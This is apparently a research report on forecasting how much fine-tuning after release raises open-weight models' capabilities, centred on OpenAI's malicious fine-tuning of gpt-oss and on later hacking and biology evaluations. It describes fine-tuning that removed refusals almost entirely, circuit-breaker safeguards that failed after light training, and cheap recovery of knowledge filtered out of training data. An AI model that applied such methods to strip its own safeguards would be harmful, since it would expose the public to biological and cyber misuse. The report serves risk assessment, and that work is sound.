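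A developer deciding whether to publish weights has the opposite interest, because the worst case depends on the best fine-tune, which in turn depends on how many people try. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real improvements, unlike leaks, usually show up in several independent fine-tunes. This test is sensible in hindsight, but the first success with a new method also shows up in only one fine-tune until somebody repeats it.

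Coverage also doesn't show how far models exceed the boundary. The coverage error is the same whether four models beat it by 1 point or by 40. The pinball loss does include the distance, but averaging it over hundreds of models makes it hard to see when one model beats the boundary by a lot.

### Predicting from benchmark scores

Before release, a developer knows a base model's test scores as well as its compute, but Zhang and colleagues found that these scores rise erratically with compute. When they ordered official base models by compute, the next model up scored lower than the one before it in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The upper limit of post-trained scores fell in 5% or 6% of cases. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because an upper limit drawn from many models will always be smoother than single scores. Still, a base model's poor score is clearly weak evidence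 that models derived from it will also score poorly.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined scores from many tests instead. A scaling law relates performance to compute, and researchers normally fit one by training a series of models of different sizes. An observational scaling law uses models that others have already published, in this case about 100. Ruan and colleagues found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Using only results from simpler tests, they could predict from these abilities how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. They could also predict how much chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting would help as models improved.

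That last result forecasts the effect of a post-training enhancement, which is what a developer wants. But both techniques already existed, and the method needs examples of a technique in use before it can project the effect onto better models. Alibaba could not have used it in September 2024 to predict how imitating R1 would affect Qwen2.5. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their own six benchmarks in a similar way, three underlying scales accounted for about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute.

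Forecasts of this kind work best when little else changes. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicts the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget of the runs used for fitting, but its models came from controlled experiments and had not been fine-tuned by a variety of outside developers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers published models. Its method, BenchPress, estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, using data on 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The completed scores put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, allowing a 5-point margin. The method could help researchers estimate release scores that nobody measured, but it can't forecast the scores of a fine-tune that doesn't exist yet.

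Direct attempts to predict the results of post-training have been less successful. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on knowledge tests such as MMLU and their later performance on HealthBench, a test with open-ended medical questions. According to the paper, existing measures capture how well a model recalls facts rather than how well it can learn to write a good answer.

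*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tests how well three predictors identify the individual problems that a base model will get better at solving after a new round of reinforcement learning. The predictors, compared on two base models, are the best available signal from the base model itself, the success rate of a larger model, and the gains of an existing version post-trained in a different project. The figures are correlations with the new run's gains, where 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one.

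| Predictor | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best signal from the base model | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gains of an existing post-trained version | 0.37 | 0.28 |

None of these correlations is high, though random variation in the measured gains would keep even an ideal predictor below 1. The post-trained version was the best predictor for both models, which suggests that different training runs tend to improve performance on the same problems. A developer could therefore post-train a model once before release to help predict where later training would improve it. However, the correlations concern which problems improve, and a later team with a better method could make much larger gains on the same problems.

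## How did OpenAI's pre-release estimate for gpt-oss fare?

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous other people could make it, a method the company calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). On most of the tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its threshold for dangerous capability. No later result contradicts that estimate, but nobody appears to have published an attempt to repeat the tests on a fine-tuned gpt-oss.

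### The imagined attacker and the comparison models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to see whether the model could reach High in biology or cybersecurity. It didn't do this for self-improvement because it thought the model was far below High there and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

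Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is larger than that of most outside fine-tunes. At the $3 or so per GPU-hour that NovaSky paid, even $1 million buys more than 300,000 GPU-hours, while Harvey used about 220,000 (on more expensive processors) to train Kimi K3 for legal work. Wallace and colleagues don't give the cost of their own runs, which may not have been in the seven figures.

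To assess absolute risk, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. It had rated o3 below High in both areas, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 should be below High too. This inference depends on how well the tests reflect dangerous work, and most of them are harmless stand-ins for it. OpenAI also ran the biology tests on the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to judge how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

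### Biology: fewer refusals and a web browser

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | Below the experts, 1 point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below both |
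| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below both |

These expert scores set a high bar. The 80%, for example, is the experts' score when their most common answer counts as their joint answer. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, according to OpenAI, and every model it tested beat that. In OpenAI's model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss rather than a near-final one, o3 scores highest on this test of practical knowledge, so the 1-point lead in the second row is not reliable.

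As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question. After malicious fine-tuning (MFT), it beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. Majority voting did not help. Removing refusals took only mild adjustment of the training settings and did not reduce general ability. The default score was therefore a very poor guide to what people could get from the weights, as it was for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got stuck in loops.

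SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with. The other models' true worst case is therefore probably higher than their measured scores, and the lead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss is probably smaller than it appeared. Even without fine-tuning, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the tests.

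This second conclusion, however, depended on timing. OpenAI began with R1-0528 as the main open comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through. Because of those two models, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If it had finished before they came out, it would have had only R1-0528 to compare with, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss had outperformed in SecureBio's tests.

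### Cybersecurity: a gain too small to measure

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

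The harder tests were five cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps. Every model scored 0% on them without hints. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imply that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none.

The two changes that helped in biology, removing refusals and training with a browser, helped little in the cybersecurity tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests. After training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, formatting tool requests wrongly or dropping a promising approach too early.

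Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the score. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and built a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions and picked the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

They also estimated what many more attempts would achieve, by fitting the curve

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

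where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With α equal to 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. A smaller α makes extra attempts count for less, as they do when a model keeps failing in the same way. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think that many attempts could be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

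The private searcher could easily make 367 attempts. GenCluster later gave the same weights up to 5,000 attempts at each part of a programming problem, which shows that people will use far more computation per task than the 12 attempts behind OpenAI's main cyber score. Its gain was in a programming contest, so it doesn't refute an estimate about hacking.

The zero scores on the cyber ranges are also weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each range. Thirty failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 9.5% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a model with that rate would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. If all five ranges are equally hard, the 150 failures together lower the limit to 2% per attempt, or a 21% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. The test also recorded only complete successes, so it can't show whether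 fine-tuning brought the model closer to one.

The cyber estimate's reliability as a forecast depends mainly on whether those general weaknesses can be fixed. Wallace and colleagues argue that a little more training could hardly fix them, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily as an agent. Kim and colleagues' later work offers some support, since raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort helped it as much on the hardest AppWorld tasks as the best new scaffold did. But if weak general skills hold the model back, a better method for training agents could raise its hacking score without any hacking data. OpenThoughts-Agent almost doubled Qwen3-32B's average score on agent benchmarks fourteen months after that model's release, though Qwen3-32B started from a much lower level than gpt-oss.

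### Where the estimate could be too low

Wallace and colleagues name three reasons why they may have missed the model's maximum capability:

1. Their training sets were small and left gaps. The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software.
2. Their scaffolds were simple. Other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of a job to several agents.
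3. They did no further pretraining, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't, including material OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

They also warn that some error bars are several points wide, so a real gain of that size could be missed.

In the model card, OpenAI describes its results in two incompatible ways. It says the biology tests were run under conditions meant to test "upper-bound capabilities", but that the results on the hacking challenges are probably "lower bounds", because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. "Lower bounds" fits both areas better, because the MFT scores are what the model achieved with the elicitation OpenAI used. The only upper bound in the documents is the conclusion that even strong fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High capability level.

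### METR's review and the missing thresholds

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for outside reviews of its method. METR (2025) reviewed an early draft with preliminary results from OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the comments. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the final paper but did not change its conclusions.

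METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The counts of how many OpenAI adopted differ slightly:

| Who counted | Recommendations adopted | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|
| METR, its own recommendations | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6, and one in part |
| OpenAI, METR's recommendations (as METR reports it) | 9 of 17 | not given |
| OpenAI, all reviewers' recommendations | 11 of 22 | 9 of 12 |

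The item that METR considered only partly addressed would explain the difference between 8 and 9. OpenAI followed 5 of 7 recommendations on elicitation but only 2 of 6 requests for additional tests. One of the urgent suggestions it turned down was to let a scaffold choose among several answers in every evaluation, which OpenAI expected to add little.

METR's main objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results along with safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

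Nobody outside OpenAI can properly score its forecast without the thresholds. METR points out that o3 was already close to High and had beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If somebody fine-tuned gpt-oss to match the experts on ProtocolQA, that gain might or might not be enough to change the rating. The public record gives only a rough range for the High threshold. OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology, and in July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

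The forecast also covers only the attacker OpenAI described, who has a seven-figure budget. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result. An attacker who started from the start-up's weights could get further than that budget would suggest, but this would not show that OpenAI's estimate was wrong.

### Later tests used the unmodified weights

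Outsiders can't easily repeat OpenAI's tests because OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned weights and has kept the questions on practical biological knowledge private. The closest later results come from similar cyber tests on the released version of gpt-oss.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included gpt-oss in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes gpt-oss-120b as one of three comparison models. Both evaluations used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking contests. OpenAI had used most of those challenges to decide when to stop its cyber training.

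| Tester and test | gpt-oss as released | Nearest part of OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | 49.5% | Professional challenges: MFT gain within the error bars, 3 points below o3 |
| Meta, Cybench, ten attempts | 27.5% | The same |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench (flaws in real web software) | 42.2% | None |
| Meta, programs with memory flaws, ten attempts | 2 of 12 | Professional challenges, which include this type |
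| Meta, Hack the Box machines, ten attempts | 0 of 10 | Cyber ranges: 0% without hints |

The last row agrees best with OpenAI's results. Meta told the models which kinds of flaw each machine had and gave them the answer to any step they failed, yet gpt-oss did not fully break into any of the machines. On average it completed 41.9% of the intermediate steps. This supports OpenAI's view that the released model could not carry out a long attack by itself, but it is not evidence for OpenAI's estimate of what fine-tuning would add.

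The two Cybench scores differ by 22 points, or almost 1 in log-odds, though they may well be for the same weights (CAISI does not state which size of gpt-oss it tested). That is far more than OpenAI's extra cyber methods added. Meta allowed only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. It also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of trying to solve it. Meta calls these answers possible "soft refusals" and suggests they may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the eight hardest challenges, while each of the other three models solved one. If so, removing refusals could raise cybersecurity scores more than OpenAI found, since OpenAI's tests had no refusals to remove.

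CAISI's higher score may also be too low. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 42.6% for gpt-oss, whereas OpenAI had published scores for gpt-oss-120b of 47.9% at the lowest reasoning effort and 62.4% at the highest. Unless the original and fine-tuned models were tested with the same set-up, a later Cybench score of 55% for a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss would show very little about how much the fine-tuning had added.

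Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3. CAISI's tests help fill that gap. In them, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by 49.5% to 35.5% on Cybench and by 42.2% to 36.0% on CVE-Bench. It also beat the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 40.0% on Cybench. The release may therefore have raised the best open-model performance more in hacking than in biology. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss had a much smaller lead, solving 11 Cybench challenges while Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder solved 10.

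Neither set of results can show improvement over time. CAISI had already used gpt-oss as a reference model in a report published eight weeks after the release, and neither tester reports any fine-tuning. It is still unknown how a version fine-tuned in 2026 would score on OpenAI's biology tests, whether a better scaffold would get the model past the first cyber range, and whether the curve that predicts 367 attempts is right.

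Another model's results suggest that hacking practice can help more than it did in OpenAI's experiment. *CT0* (2026) describes a version of Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B model specialized for cybersecurity. It solved 21.1% of 171 Cybench subtasks, compared with 7.6% for the original model, a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. Both findings could hold if small models with less training as agents have more left to learn. Even so, it is risky to apply OpenAI's near-zero cyber gain to other open models.

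Attackers may also have had little reason to keep working on gpt-oss, because by mid-2026 newer open models could do much more without any fine-tuning. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. The result can't be used to score OpenAI's forecast, because AISI's network is not one of OpenAI's five ranges and AISI did not report a score for gpt-oss, but it does show how quickly a comparison with "existing open models" goes out of date.

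### What other developers have estimated

No other developer of a leading open-weight model is known to have published a study like OpenAI's. The closest is Meta's report on Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. Meta tested the model for cyber, chemical and biological risks before release, tried several system prompts and reported the best results. But it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, whereas OpenAI had assumed an attacker with that expertise. Meta acknowledges that a fuller evaluation would include such training and plans to add it.

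Meta instead based its case for releasing Code World Model on a comparison with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. The model generally did no better than these three, so Meta concluded that releasing it would add little risk. For example, it solved 10 Cybench challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. This argument also assumes that fine-tuning and extra computation would improve all these models by similar amounts, which Meta did not test. The GenCluster experiments give reason to doubt that assumption, because extra attempts helped gpt-oss more than Qwen3.

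Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cyber tests of a much larger model, as well as pre-release tests by the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular. None of the headings in its safety evaluations mentions adversarial fine-tuning. Its main safety figure is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues had criticised reliance on such figures because they describe only a model as released. Their training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero.

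According to the Beam report, Reflection AI trained Beam with reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, about 7 million GPU-hours, and scores kept rising with "no sign of a plateau". Beam would therefore probably score higher with more training. But another month at that scale would cost more than $20 million at NovaSky's hourly price, well beyond the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined.

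## Do the gains extend to dangerous capabilities?

Most of the gains measured so far are in mathematics, programming and office work, but decisions to publish weights depend mainly on what models can do in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If models improved by similar amounts in every field, a developer could use the many fine-tunes people have made for harmless skills to estimate how much a dangerous skill could improve.

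Gains plausibly differ between fields. Post-training can teach a model to reason longer, check its work and use tools better without teaching it new facts. But a model can't work out by reasoning what a particular laboratory experiment found if that result was missing from its training data. On this view, skills that depend on reasoning or agency (carrying out a long task with tools) should improve a lot after release, while skills that depend on specialised knowledge should improve little. The difference between the fitted limits for MMLU-Pro and mathematics is consistent with this view, but biology and hacking provide more direct evidence.

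### Biology scores barely move without biology data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological weapons. The questions are fairly harmless and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the paper also reports results on 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options alone. The table compares scores on those questions before and after general post-training.

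| Comparison | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base model and Google's tuned version | 52.4% | 53.7% | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model and Ai2's tuned version | 58.3% | 56.5% | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's tuned version and Ai2's later Tulu 3 | 64.6% | 61.4% | −0.14 |

Only the last row could show a post-release gain, because Ai2 made Tulu 3 from Llama's base model months after Meta released it, but the score in that row fell. None of these projects was meant to teach the models about biological threats, so the table shows only that such knowledge doesn't grow as a side effect of other training.

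### Models that never saw the material

In the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model used all the data. For two others, the team removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, those containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 that are typical of papers on biological threats. For one of these two, the "weak filter" model, they restored some of the harmless documents late in training.

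On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Filtering hardly changed general ability. Practice on nearly 100,000 examples of other questions added about 2 points to both the weak-filter and unfiltered models, so the gap between them was not just due to unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers it had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reports that the filtered models improved but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, was much weaker. It stopped working after a little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text.

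This is good evidence that knowledge is slow to add, but the computation is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

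If a fine-tune raised the weak-filter model's score to the unfiltered model's, the gain would be 0.40 in log-odds, or 0.87 after correcting for guessing. Neither figure is small compared with the gains from ordinary fine-tunes. Filtering makes a low release score harder to raise, but the developer still can't treat that score as an upper bound.

Developers may be able to raise the cost further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models to predict medical text badly while learning everything else. These models then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on medical text as models trained with filtering alone. However, medical text is easy to find, and if the same factor applied to the $50 run, it would still cost only about $1,000.

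### When the missing data are public

Maiwald and colleagues repeated the filtering experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but left their other predictions almost unchanged. As the argument about knowledge predicts, the models did not make up for the missing data by generalising from other proteins.

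But fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost less than $80 in processor time and used at most about 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining. Most of these sequences are in public databases, so a fine-tuner avoids the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues rely on.

A better version of the argument is therefore that gains in knowledge depend on who has the data. A model can catch up with little computation if suitable data is available, but otherwise post-training adds almost nothing. Size may also matter, since recovery took at least three times as much computation for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the one with 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They measured prediction, not the ability to cause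 harm, and trained each model only once.

When a model refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on the long biology questions, its release score doesn't show whether the knowledge is already in the weights. This is another problem for the argument, which assumes that release scores measure a model's knowledge.

### Looking up what the model doesn't know

A filtered model with a search tool could look up facts it doesn't remember. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this improvement, but no combination of safeguards still worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same test with the summaries.

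The test makes retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because EleutherAI gave the model exactly the right passage. A real user would have to find that passage among misleading or conflicting ones. But finding and comparing sources is the kind of agent skill that improves after release, so missing knowledge would limit a model less as agents get better.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when someone needs a single fact, but less so when a novice doesn't know what to search for or can't understand the papers.

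A second reply is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and seldom write down, so search engines and collections of papers cannot easily supply it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of experts on practical laboratory questions, which fits this reply, but those were written tests. None of the studies described here measured whether a fine-tuned open model helps people do better laboratory work, so the reply is plausible, but no measured gain supports it.

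### Hacking scores move a lot

Cyber skill is a better test of the other half of the argument. In Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, researchers at Amazon and Monash University turned 658 old capture-the-flag challenges into a training environment. They kept 486 recordings of successful attempts by two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on these recordings and tested the fine-tuned models on 323 other challenges. Cyber-Zero, an earlier project by some of the same people, had used 9,464 synthetic recordings and achieved only slightly better results.

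Two projects in 2026 worked on flaws in real software instead of puzzles. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes training on a few thousand recordings of work on publicly catalogued flaws. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 256 processors to fine-tune the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on successful runs by Z.AI's GLM-5.2. They tested the resulting model, OpenAegis, on CyberGym, which gives a model an hour to reproduce each known flaw.

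| Released model | Project | Test | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CTF-Dojo | 323 challenges | 14.2% | 18.9% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | CTF-Dojo | 323 challenges | 18.6% | 25.7% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | CTF-Dojo | 323 challenges | 20.3% | 31.9% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | Cyber-Zero | 323 challenges | 20.3% | 33.4% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | CVE-Factory | LiveCVEBench | 5.3% | 35.8% | 2.30 |
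| Qwen3.5-397B | CyberFactory | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% | 1.19 |

These are all gains over default scores, and Alibaba predicted none of them. The CTF-Dojo figures probably understate the gain, because the 323 challenges range from school puzzles to professional contests. On the three separate collections, Qwen3-32B gained between 0.86 and 1.39, though the largest gain was only from two to seven solved challenges out of 40. Scores were still rising almost linearly when Zhuo and colleagues ran out of recordings.

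Much smaller efforts can also produce gains. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight GPU-hours to raise an agent's score on the school-level collection by more than 40% of its starting value. That much compute would cost about $24 at NovaSky's price.

Some evidence suggests that these gains come from agency and not from new facts about security. Yang and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen3.5 almost never followed a systematic procedure for validating its findings, while OpenAegis did so about once per attempt. The CVE-Factory training also helped with debugging and other tasks unrelated to security. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a large benchmark, CAIBench, on which models' knowledge of security did not translate into an ability to attack or defend. The same paper warns that a captured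 flag doesn't show how the model got it, so some training recordings and solved test challenges may involve shortcuts that would not work elsewhere.

A large gain also doesn't always make a model much more capable than the open models already available. OpenAegis beat one of these, Kimi K2.7, by only 6.4 points on CyberGym.

### Typical gains are similar, but one model's are not

The ten cyber gains have a median of about 0.6. They include the gains for Cyber-Zero's two smaller models (0.60 and 0.59), CT0's gain of 1.2, and OpenAI's gain on gpt-oss, which is counted as zero. The median is almost the same for the six gains compared earlier, which came from fine-tuning for agent work, law and general ability. This is weak support for applying typical error sizes to hacking, because nine of the ten cyber gains were on Alibaba's models and six used the same challenges.

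Carrying over an error for one particular model works much less well:

| Released model | Gain on other work | Gain on hacking or security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.23 (agent benchmarks) | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.01 (agent benchmarks) | 0.61 to 2.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.32 (four groups of benchmarks) | 1.19 |

Qwen3.5-397B had seemed to have little room for improvement, but Yang and colleagues' gain with it on CyberGym was almost four times as large, in log-odds, as Thomson Reuters' gain. Much of the difference is probably because Thomson Reuters was improving many abilities at once, while Yang and colleagues were improving mainly one.

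### Where an error estimate is possible

There are enough measurements in mathematics, programming and general agent work to estimate how far default scores understate what models can do. For hacking puzzles and work on known software flaws, there are enough for a rough estimate, mostly for Alibaba's models. For long attacks on networks, the measurements don't support even a rough estimate, because gpt-oss scored zero even after fine-tuning.

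In biology, there is enough evidence to expect that general post-training adds almost no specialised knowledge, but too little to estimate the gain from a determined effort with good data. Only OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covers such an effort on a leading open model. For models of proteins and genomes, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) called elicitation "underexplored", and the recovery experiments by Maiwald and colleagues used only one model family.

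This record has no before-and-after scores for chemistry or hands-on laboratory work. A developer who needs a figure for either has to use one from another field, and the Qwen results suggest that such a figure can be wrong by about 0.9 log-odds in either direction, even for the same weights.

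## How can the record be turned into a distribution of forecast errors?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs a distribution of forecast errors, which shows how large past errors were and how often each size occurred. In an invented example, half of past models might have gained less than 0.6 in log-odds within a year, and one in twenty more than 2. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide which results count as cases and how many of those cases are independent.

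The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the kind of pre-release estimate to score. Default scores, elicited scores and stated bounds give different errors for the same model, so they don't belong in one distribution.
2. Fix the scale and the time since release. OpenThoughts' fine-tunes raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's log-odds on AIME 2024 by 0.85 after four months, 2.2 after seven and 2.5 after nine, so the error for that model depends on the date.
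3. Choose a reference class, meaning a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative about it.
4. For each case, subtract the estimate from the later result.
5. Report the median and other quantiles, each with its own margin of uncertainty.

Since most developers published only default scores, the error is usually the same number as the post-release gain.

Step 3 takes the most judgement. The six gains from fine-tuning for agent work, law and general ability have a median of about 0.6, while reasoning distillation added around 2 to the Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2024. Deciding whether to include distillation in the reference class can therefore affect the result more than any later step. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. For example, the record has only two models with more than 100 billion parameters that were fine-tuned for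 hacking. Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.19, and gpt-oss-120b gained roughly nothing.

### The 14 techniques of the 2023 survey

The survey by Davidson and colleagues is convenient to practise on because it puts 14 techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It contains no forecasts, so its figures are errors only if the forecaster expected each technique to add nothing. It also doesn't measure gains at a fixed time after release, and it covers only techniques that worked well enough to publish.

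For 11 of the techniques, the survey's table has one headline figure. The other three have two, because the gain varied between groups of benchmarks: 5 and 67 for data cleaning, 6 and 2,000 for data cleaning with majority voting, and 130 and 3,900 for InstructGPT. Many of the figures are minimums ("over 20"), but suppose for now that they are exact. With the lower figure for each technique, the CEGs in order are

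5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 13, 20, 22, 26, 26, 43, 130.

The median lies halfway between the seventh and eighth values, 10 and 13, which gives 11.5. With the higher figures, the list is

6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 13, 20, 22, 26, 26, 43, 67, 2,000, 3,900,

and the median is 21. InstructGPT also showed no gain on many benchmarks. Entering it as 1 in the first list would lower that median to 10.

These medians are uncertain. If the 14 values are independent draws from one distribution, each has a 50% chance of falling below the true median. The true median is below the fourth-smallest value only if three or fewer values fall below the true median, which has a probability of 2.9%. The probability that it is above the eleventh-smallest value is also 2.9%. The range from the fourth value to the eleventh therefore contains the true median about 94% of the time. That range is 8 to 26 for the lower figures and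 10 to 43 for the higher ones.

The upper tail is much less certain:

| | Lower figures | Higher figures | Higher figures without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 11.5 | 21 | 16.5 |
| 90% quantile | 38 | 1,420 | 41 |
| Mean | 24 | 440 | 22 |

Removing two entries barely changes the median but divides the 90% quantile by about 35. The 90% quantile of 1,420 isn't really a measurement, because a spreadsheet gets it by interpolating linearly between the twelfth value (67) and the thirteenth (2,000). Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 720. The two largest entries are also doubtful. Using 520 for InstructGPT, as one of the survey's footnotes does, reduces the 90% quantile to about 380.

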